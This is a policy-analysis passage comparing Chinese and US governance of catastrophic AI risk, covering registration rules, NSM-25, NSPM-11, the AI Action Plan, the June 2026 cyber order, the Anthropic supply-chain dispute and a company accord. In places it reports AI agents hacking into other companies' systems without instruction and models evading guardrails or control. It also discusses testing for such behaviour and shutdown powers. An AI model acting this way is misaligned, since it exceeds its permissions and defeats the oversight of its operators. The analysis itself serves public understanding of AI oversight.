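This seems sensible because it uses a procedure that companies already know. The proposal acknowledges that tests can only find dangers someone thought to test for, and that companies checking themselves may underreport. The no-blame inquiry may be the hardest part to introduce. It is meant to let staff speak freely, but engineers would have good reason to keep quiet if they knew that, under the emergency plan, the findings of an official investigation are grounds for holding people responsible.

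### Which duties are law

| Instrument | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Binding on providers of public services | Registration and assessment before release |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Law | AI risk monitoring, assessment and oversight in general terms |
| National emergency response plan (2025) | Party and government plan, mainly binding officials | AI safety as one of many matters to monitor |
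| Basic requirements for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | 31 risks in content, discrimination, commerce, rights and reliability |
| Emergency guide for generative AI (2025) | Guidance | Preparing for and responding to security incidents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024 and 2025 versions) | Guidance | Loss of control; nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber misuse |

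The 2025 standard is more binding in practice than the label "recommended" suggests. It spells out how to meet the Interim Measures, and Zhang and colleagues describe its steps as ones that providers must pass before offering a model to the public. If TC260 added a biological-weapons test to the standard's 31 risks, companies would probably have to take it seriously.

The amended Cybersecurity Law has more authority but much less detail. Zhang and colleagues report that it adds language on monitoring, assessing and overseeing AI risks and supports using AI in cyber defence. They mention no duty to test whether models could help with weapons or escape human control. The amendment might later give regulators a legal basis for imposing one.

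Some models are already tested for cyber misuse, though the law does not require it. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, published an assessment of fifteen code-writing models from the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. It judged two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model, which is the kind of thing a catastrophic-risk test should measure. Zhang and colleagues report no regulatory consequences for the two models.

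The national legislature had not passed an AI-specific law when their paper appeared, although the State Council had repeatedly indicated that drafts were under way. The best-known text is a model law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who released version 3.0 in March 2025. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the model law is not a government draft. It would require licences for high-risk applications and protect employees who report serious dangers or falsified safety assessments. That protection would ease some of the engineer's worry about speaking up. In spring 2025 the newsletter also found that, apart from TC260's framework, Chinese rules and standards contained little about the combined risks of AI and biology.

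### Can the state stop a dangerous model?

There is no evidence that any Chinese state body has an express power to stop a model's release for catastrophic risk alone. Zhang and colleagues identify none in their survey of Chinese rules, and their main recommendation would make little sense if registration already depended on catastrophic-risk tests. Regulators can refuse to register a model, but their stated grounds mostly concern content, rights and reliability. Registration also applies to services offered to the public, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it, and loss of control could begin during that internal use.

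Officials do have broader powers that they might stretch to cover AI, such as the technology reviews under the 2015 National Security Law. The emergency plan also lets authorities suspend work, production and public activities, where the law allows, after issuing an alert for a natural disaster, accident or public health event that is imminent or becoming more likely. An official who believed that a model was about to cause such an event might use an alert to shut down a data centre, though alerts are poorly suited to blocking a model's release.

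The government can act quickly on AI risks that are far from catastrophic, as it did in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. OpenClaw had spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments when CNCERT warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing the familiar concern of data security.

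For now, testing for catastrophic risk depends largely on the developers, and their record is poor. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. None had done so by the time of Zhang and colleagues' survey, though several foreign signatories had also broken the promise. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but it hasn't released the results.

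## What did the 2024 US national security memorandum say, and what replaced it?

Joe Biden's memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, named dangers that China has mostly addressed through guidance, including AI-assisted weapons and models that act maliciously on their own. It instructed American agencies to test AI models for these dangers, though companies could refuse the tests. Donald Trump's NSPM-11, which replaced it in June 2026, deals mainly with the AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use. Its public text is mostly about getting them the best models quickly and ensuring that nobody else can switch those models off.

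### The three aims of NSM-25

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) set three objectives. The United States should lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and work with allies on international rules that make AI safe and trustworthy elsewhere.

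The first aim was largely industrial policy. Biden made it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreign AI specialists work in the country, and he told officials to streamline permits for data centres and the power lines that feed them. He justified this partly on safety grounds. He argued that a technological lead would let the United States and like-minded countries deal with misuse and accidents together, while losing it would erode safety and human rights worldwide. That may be right, but trying to protect a lead can also work against safety. A government that is well ahead has time to test a model for months, but it has a reason to skip the tests if it fears losing its lead. NSM-25, like China's rule about planning development and security together, gives officials little help in choosing between testing and speed.

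Under the second aim, agencies would buy AI faster, share models with one another and follow written limits on how they used it. Under the third, the State Department had 120 days to produce a strategy for international AI norms, including guidance on engaging with competitors.

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, so all its deadlines except two for setting up committees came due under Trump. In January 2025 Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order that had called for NSM-25, but he left the memorandum in force for another sixteen months. Its text is therefore better evidence of what Biden wanted than of what the agencies did.

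### Who would test the models

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, became the government's main point of contact with AI developers. It would arrange voluntary tests of frontier models before and after release, and it had 180 days to try to test at least two unreleased models.

Under NSM-25, after a company finished training a new model, AISI would ask to test whether it could help with cyberattacks or speed up work on biological or chemical weapons. AISI would also check whether the model could carry out malicious actions on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The last two tests are the closest NSM-25 comes to addressing loss of control.

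Other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields. The National Security Agency (NSA) would measure how much the model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would assess nuclear and radiological risk and complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving the model. It would test the model as supplied and after extra training that might bring out more of its abilities. Secrecy makes sense because the testers would use restricted data and classified threat information.

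Classified testing for biological and chemical risk was at an earlier stage. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and AISI had 210 days to write a plan, and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project. The planners also had to make sure that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development, a problem when a government tests how much a model could help someone make a pathogen.

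All the agencies would send their results to AISI within 30 days. If a model looked dangerous, AISI would tell the developer and recommend remedies, but the developer could release the model without adopting them. A presidential memorandum directs government agencies, not private companies, so Biden could hardly have used one to require developers to get a licence. China, by contrast, made registration mandatory but did not require tests for catastrophic risk.

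Biden's NSM-25 defines AI safety as reducing harm from malicious use, accidents and unintended behaviour, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage. It therefore places misuse under safety, whereas Zhao's scheme places it under security.

### Foreign spies and model weights

Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to get American AI advances to serve their own security goals. He gave officials 90 days to review whether the government's intelligence priorities covered threats to American AI and chipmaking. Intelligence agencies then had to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them. The committee that reviews foreign investment would consider whether a deal exposed training techniques or "critical technical artifacts", mainly a model's weights.

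This part of NSM-25 is closer to the threat-based framing than the part on testing, because it involves an adversary and an intelligence service to counter it. Keeping model weights secret stops a rival from catching up cheaply, but it may also help prevent a catastrophe by keeping a dangerous model away from people who would strip out its safeguards.

### What agencies could not do with AI

A companion document set limits on the government's own use of AI. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited nine kinds of use. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

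- track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing of the system and oversight by trained staff
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning
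- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Some of the bans, such as those on "unlawfully" suppressing speech or disadvantaging people, added little to existing law. The nuclear ban matters most for catastrophic risk, because an AI system that misclassified a harmless signal as an incoming missile could do enormous damage if no person checked its output.

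Agencies could use AI for other sensitive purposes if they took precautions. These "high-impact" uses included work on biological, chemical or nuclear materials that could accidentally be turned into weapons, and malicious software that rewrites itself without human oversight and might spread. An agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and drop the project if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. Agencies could waive these requirements. The framework did not cover autonomous weapons because the Pentagon already had a policy for them, Directive 3000.09.

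### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet on NSPM-11, says the old memorandum burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single vendors. The memorandum's text gives little support to the second claim, since Biden had asked officials to simplify procurement so that less experienced companies could compete and the government could choose from a wide range of systems. Some agencies may still have come to depend on one supplier, though Biden didn't tell them to.

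NSPM-11 has four pillars. Under *adoption*, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give national security staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Under *adaptation*, they should adjust commercial or open-source models from a variety of suppliers, and build their own only where security or the mission requires it.

Under *assurance*, the systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, agencies must test them, and no vendor or adversary may be able to disable them. Under *accountability*, agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance.

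| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026, public text) |
|---|---|---|
| Named dangers | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological misuse; malicious autonomous behaviour; foreign theft; harm to rights | Rivals' military AI; dependence on one vendor; disabled or altered systems; copying of American models; censorship, bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Lead agencies | Commerce (through AISI) for industry testing; NSA for cyber; Energy for nuclear; several for biology and chemistry | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, NSA and Energy, with White House science and budget officials |
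| Limits on government use | Nine prohibited uses and minimum safeguards for high-impact ones, in the companion framework | General bans under the accountability pillar; detailed policy to follow |
| Treatment of vendors | Voluntary testing; help against foreign spies; wider competition for contracts | Several vendors at once; no power to disable systems; loss of contracts for repeated violations; voluntary security partnerships |

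### What NSPM-11 leaves out and what it adds

Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, is addressed to 15 officials, compared with 26 for Biden's. Those dropped include the Secretary of Commerce, the health secretary, and the heads of the National Science Foundation and the pandemic preparedness office. The White House's public text of NSPM-11 does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear risk, or use the word "safety".

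The administration may still have a policy on these risks. NSPM-11 is about AI inside the national security agencies, and Commerce still has a testing body, CAISI, the successor to AISI. Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, which might cover biological weapons. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, which covered adversaries' use of AI among other matters. But companies can't learn from a secret annex which dangers to test for, and it can't reassure other governments that the United States takes those dangers seriously.

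NSPM-11 does include two terms relevant to loss of control. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A model that escaped human control would, by definition, lack controllability. Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on both, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods.

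Progress on either would be useful beyond the military, but the requirement applies only to systems that national security agencies adopt. If an AI agent on a Pentagon network began sending files it had no reason to access, the operators should be able to notice and stop it. For a model that did the same inside a company's laboratory before any agency had bought it, NSPM-11 offers only voluntary partnerships, which involve sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and attacking models in joint exercises to find their weaknesses. One stated purpose of the partnerships is to stop "distillation" attacks, in which someone trains a cheaper copy of a model on its answers.

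Steerability also doesn't ensure good objectives. A perfectly steerable model would follow a reckless order as reliably as a sensible one, so its safety would depend on the chain of command that Trump's accountability pillar relies on.

### Anthropic and the power to switch a system off

The vendor clause prohibits any company or adversary from having the ability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause could be read either way on whether approval would also permit a shutdown. In its fact sheet, the White House takes the looser reading, under which a vendor may disable, degrade or modify a system only with prior approval.

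The concern behind this is reasonable, since a commander who relies on a model to sort satellite images during a crisis cannot have the supplier turn it off over a policy disagreement. But a supplier that can intervene can also stop a model that has started to misbehave. Under NSPM-11 the supplier would have to convince officials first, which makes it more important that officials monitor the system well themselves.

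The clause followed a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier company to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic says in a court petition, summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, then insisted that September on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

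On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March, under two laws. The Pentagon's information chief then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

NSPM-11, issued three months later, made the government's position general policy. It requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against any of the four pillars. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, for instance for urgent operations, sharing threat intelligence or testing, so a company could lose its contracts and still have its models tested.

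The courts have disagreed so far, mainly because the two laws differ. A federal judge in California struck down one designation on 27 August. The law behind that designation concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not count. The judge also ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's free speech rights, according to The Vanguard USA.

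On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training restrictions into Claude, whatever its motives. The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted over the contract, not in retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the whole federal government.

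Judge Karen Henderson dissented because the words around "manipulate" describe hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. The National Law Review suggests that a software supplier that can cut off customers for not paying might also count as a risk.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

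This episode comes closer to securitization in the strict sense than Trump's order of 2 June does. Hegseth claimed an "urgent national security interest" and used a power that goes well beyond cancelling a contract, and a court, one plausible audience for that claim, let his action stand. But the majority was interpreting a procurement law and did not have to accept that Claude's restrictions threatened the nation's survival.

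Surveillance is outside catastrophic-risk safety as defined here, and the dispute over autonomous weapons was mostly about who decides. But the majority's reasoning could apply beyond these two issues, because a refusal to help design a pathogen is also a restriction that a developer trains into a model. Nothing in the case suggests that the Pentagon objects to such refusals, but a company that wants to keep them in the models it sells to the Pentagon may now need its agreement.

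### Is NSPM-11 more cautious or less?

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC objects that Trump removed the framework's concrete prohibitions and safeguards and put nothing comparable in their place. It also notes that the new memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections cover many noncitizens too. A memorandum can't take those rights away, but it can influence whose rights officials remember to check. EPIC's main objection describes the text well, but it would weaken if the detailed governance policy that Trump ordered turned out to contain similar limits.

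Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, takes almost the opposite view. He sees NSPM-11 and the order of 2 June as a retreat from the hands-off approach of 2025, after models had evaded their guardrails and Anthropic's Claude Mythos had proved very good at finding software flaws. His evidence includes the testing requirements, the surveillance ban and the power to end contracts. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption.

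They are partly using different baselines. Klare compares NSPM-11 with Trump's earlier policy, and he has a point there. Compared with NSM-25, the new memorandum has fewer safeguards against dangerous models. The surveillance ban covers only unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, and the contract clause does more to protect the government from its suppliers than to protect people from AI. Klare's argument works better for the June order, which concerns flaws in models before their public release.

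The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published a more mixed verdict in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" in policy for the national security agencies. Both presidents kept humans in the chain of command responsible and wanted national security rules to match civilian ones where possible. He questions whether anyone will trust this White House to apply its own principles, given how it has treated limits on executive power. He also asks what the country gains by depriving itself of a leading AI company's technology.

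Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says the larger change is that Trump brings testing of frontier models inside the agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract, whereas Biden routed testing through a civilian standards body and pressed for shared international norms. Nguyen thinks Trump's approach can work if the government builds the means to verify what it buys. But he says the Anthropic dispute did not settle whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what the military may do with AI, and he wants Congress to write the limits into law.

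Horowitz is right about how agencies use AI, and Nguyen's account better explains what happened to the rest of NSM-25. Trump did not carry over the part that dealt with models the public might use and agreements with other countries.

### Which follow-up documents have appeared?

Trump's 90-day deadlines expired on 3 September 2026. By then, the Pentagon had to update Directive 3000.09, and officials had to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems and prepare the classified annex and a plan for computing resources.

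There is no known press report of a revised Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or made the change without publicity. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the revision might radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare, while Horowitz called it common sense and said it was already expected. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for a modest update to definitions that nobody can agree on. Without the new text, we can't tell whose view was closest.

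The status of the governance policy is also unclear. The policy matters more to EPIC's complaint than the weapons directive does, because any successor to the 2024 prohibitions would naturally appear in it. The annex could exist without outsiders knowing.

The Pentagon has issued other documents, but it does not present any of them as carrying out NSPM-11. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in force since 8 September. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon does not expect to create the command for another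 year, which leaves time to finish the weapons directive first.

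## How do the 2025 AI Action Plan and the orders after it treat dangerous models?

NSPM-11 applies to the AI that national security agencies use. For the models that companies offer to everyone else, the Trump administration's policy comes mainly from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order of 2 June 2026, and an accord that six companies signed in September 2026. None of these lets officials block the release of a dangerous model. The plan covers cyberattacks and weapons, and the June order covers only cyber skills, while the accord also covers models that break into systems without being told to.

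### A race to win by removing rules

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published by the White House, says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the most economically and militarily. The plan says regulation slows the private companies that build this ecosystem, so the government should remove rules it doesn't need. In a statement at the front of the plan, Trump calls unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative.

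The White House used security language mainly to justify having fewer rules, whereas governments often use it to justify new powers. And it wants to protect American primacy, which the United States could lose and still survive. For both reasons, the plan is a poor example of securitization in the strict sense, despite its security language.

The plan has three pillars. The first, innovation, covers deregulation, open models, and wider use of AI by companies, civilian agencies and the armed forces. The second, infrastructure, covers data centres, electricity and chip factories. The third, international diplomacy and security, covers selling American AI to allies, tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and opposing Chinese influence in the bodies that write international rules.

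The White House budget office would help every federal agency find and repeal rules that hinder AI. Officials would also review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, opened under Biden. Agencies that fund AI projects would consider a state's AI laws when awarding money, but should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. It is unclear whether a state law requiring developers to test for biological weapons risk would count as prudent or burdensome.

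The White House compares the AI competition to the space race. That race had a finish everyone could see, reaching the Moon, but the plan doesn't define a point at which the United States would have won in AI and could slow down. An official who wants to spend another month testing a model will therefore always face the objection that the race is still on.

The plan also encourages open models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House says they help startups and researchers and could become global standards, giving them "geostrategic value". The plan lets developers choose between open and closed release. Its section on open models doesn't discuss the risk of someone stripping the safeguards from a downloaded copy, which China's safety framework does mention.

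### The plan's less noticed safety measures

Four of the plan's thirty sections deal mainly with dangerous or unreliable models. The most relevant one covers testing frontier models. The White House accepts that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI would work with developers and expert agencies to test for these risks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, the legal researcher Bullock (2025) put this section at the top of his list but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

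The White House argues that because American companies lead in AI, the dangers in their models will probably soon appear in the models of foreign adversaries. That is a good reason to test early, and a test of whether a model can help someone make pathogens works the same way whoever the government fears. On this reasoning, though, the results are mainly intelligence about a future enemy. If officials learned that an American model could help an amateur make a pathogen, they would know what to expect from a rival's model a year later, but the plan doesn't tell them what to do about the American model.

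The measures on biosecurity are the strictest. Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialist companies, so someone who wanted to build a virus might try to buy its genome in pieces. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that check both the requested sequence and the customer. The White House wants ways to enforce this, because it considers voluntary promises insufficient. Suppliers would also share data to help identify malicious customers. These checks would help even if someone got advice on building a virus from an open model or a Chinese one, because they would still need the DNA. The requirement doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, though a supplier with good procedures would presumably screen everyone.

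A third section covers research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a particular output), control systems and robustness against deliberate manipulation. The White House admits that developers often cannot explain what their models do, which makes the models hard to predict. It proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and an event where academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

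The stated purpose of this research is to let the United States use AI more fully in defence and other high-stakes work. But a method that reveals why a military model chose a target could also reveal that a commercial model is deceiving its developer. Although the plan never describes loss of control as a danger in its own right, it would fund some of the research needed to prevent it.

The fourth section is about the science of testing. CAISI would publish guidelines for agencies and hold at least two meetings a year to share methods. The White House adds that regulators should, over time, explore using test results when they apply existing law, which is the closest the plan comes to giving a bad result legal consequences.

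In the plan, the White House also wants emergency teams to prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services. It would set up a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security and revise the government's instructions for responding to cyber incidents. Like China's emergency plan, these measures cover accidents in general.

### What CAISI was told to do

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI seven weeks before the plan came out. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. He kept the centre inside the department's standards agency, as industry's main contact with the government on testing commercial AI. Its tasks are to:

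- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons
- compare American and adversary AI systems, and track the use of foreign ones
- look for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems
- help industry develop voluntary standards, and develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems
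- resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments

In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) treats the change of name as a shift from reducing long-term risk towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The last item on the list, lobbying against other countries' rules, supports him, since a safety institute would not normally do that. His description fits testing for misuse less well, because the cyber, biological and chemical tests all remained.

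Lutnick's list preserved less of the testing for loss of control. It has no equivalent, for American models, of NSM-25's tests for malicious autonomous behaviour, and it mentions covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. NSM-25 stayed in force until June 2026, so the centre may formally have had both sets of instructions for a year.

The word "demonstrable" may also matter, because the best time to prepare for a model that evades its operators is before one exists, when nobody can yet demonstrate the danger. Starting with dangers that testers can measure is still sensible.

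### The order of 2 June 2026, step by step

Executive Order 14409 is mostly about defending computer systems. It gave agencies 30 days to start better protecting military, intelligence and civilian networks. It also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Members would search for software flaws without duplicating one another's work, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which patches to distribute first.

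The part on frontier models gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model, after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
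3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, after which the developer can release the model publicly whenever it likes. They are a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would be within the terms. Even the determination that a model is covered depends on the developer requesting it.

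For cyber risk, the process makes sense even without a power to block a model's release. If a new model can find a flaw in software that many hospitals use, the clearinghouse can use early access to find the same flaw and distribute a patch before criminals have the model. Trump wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, among others, to have better tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

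This approach would work badly for biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen in a month. For such threats, early access to a model is mainly useful if someone can then restrict it. The order doesn't provide for restricting models, and its benchmark doesn't measure biological risk, so the Action Plan's tests for weapons risks still depend on CAISI's voluntary agreements.

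The order also moved the lead on cyber risk from CAISI to the security agencies. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of the standards agency that houses CAISI, is only consulted. The NSA has far more experience with offensive hacking than CAISI, so it may well run better tests, but outside researchers will find them harder to check.

The licensing clause is narrower than summaries of it suggest. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials cannot cite that section as authority to require one, but the clause doesn't remove their powers under other laws, such as export controls, or prevent Congress from passing a licensing law.

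Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws against hacking and fraud. This approach fits a criminal who uses an AI agent as a tool better than it fits a developer whose agent breaks in without instructions.

### The May draft and Claude Mythos

Trump had nearly issued the order in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting leading AI executives. Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the final text as nearly identical.

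The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while the signed order allows up to 30. The White House also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days of access. The shorter period gave the companies much of what they wanted, but the comparison doesn't show why Trump declined to sign in May.

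It also limits what testers can learn. A month is enough to run a prepared set of hacking exercises, but it leaves less time to retrain a model in ways that might bring out hidden abilities, or to repeat a test after the developer changes the model's safeguards.

The order doesn't name Claude Mythos, but Klare links the change in policy to that model. The House Republican Policy Committee describes the threat as models that find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex operations with little human help, which sounds very like Mythos. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta urged the government in an open letter to "deliberately pace" AI development, and it connects the letter to the security problems that Mythos and other threats had raised.

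Mythos probably explains much of why the government, after a year of removing rules, wanted to see models early. It would also explain why the order covers only cyber capabilities. The administration responded to a danger that one company had already shown to be real, which fits Lutnick's instruction to focus on demonstrable risks.

### Has anyone used the framework?

An official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the government finished the voluntary framework in August. The government did not publish the text, which was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other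 governments.

The Blaze summarizes an Axios report that drew on three sources connected to the order. They said the framework covers closed models but not open ones. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a secure environment, and the developer's own employees would have limited use of it. Nobody can check these second-hand claims against the text.

If the exemption is real, it is a serious gap, because the one kind of release that a developer can't take back would get no review. The limit on employees is more encouraging, because it would apply to internal use, where loss of control could begin. But it would come late, since staff would probably have worked with the model for months before the review.

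The Blaze raises the opposite objection, that a month's pause gives China more time to steal American technology and catch up. Theft is a real risk, but a review in a secure environment shouldn't increase it much. The lost time matters less if developers schedule the review to overlap with other pre-launch work than if reviews delay every model by a month.

The government intervened in model releases before the framework existed. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an informal process in June and July with no published criteria or deadlines. In that period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before a wider release. The government also approved a limited set of organizations for access without saying how it chose them. De Mooy thinks companies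 probably complied because resisting would have hurt them more than complying.

Those events give some support to Conner's description of the system as "de facto" licensing, since a company that expects a shutdown if it refuses a voluntary review has little choice. But the export control order rested on other powers, and one shutdown doesn't show what would happen to a company that simply declined a review. In one respect the arrangement may be worse than a licence, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria and challenge a refusal.

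De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, and that its tests may need to stay classified. She wants officials to publish the threshold that triggers a review, as they have long done for encryption. Exporters could look up the key length that brought a product under control. Cyber skill is harder to express as a single number, and computing power is only a rough guide to it. She suggests adding a public screening test alongside the classified ones, which would still let developers know in advance whether to expect a review.

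It is not clear whether any named model has gone through the finished framework. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 came before the framework was finished, so it shows that the government could get early access but not how well the formal process works.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company would monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and prevent the models from hacking or gaining unauthorized access. An internal team would make sure these controls work, an outside auditor would check them, and a board committee would review compliance.

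The White House accord covers more than the June order. The companies promise to monitor models during training and to stop them from entering technical systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Such intrusions are a loss-of-control problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported cases in which their own agents hacked into other companies' systems.

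Trump's public comments were less cautious. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he blamed "negative forces" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about loss of control and asked for slower development. Yet he signed an agreement that addresses some of Amodei's concerns. The companies may have wanted it more than he did, or he may have preferred a short pledge to the regulation others were demanding.

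Crowell & Moring see the accord as a move away from the June order and towards what Trump calls "self-policing". They are right about who does the checking, since the NSA runs the tests under the order, while under the accord each company hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client. But the order was voluntary too, and the accord covers more of the dangers that could lead to a catastrophe. The order does not, for example, require a company to look for signs that its model was evading control during training.

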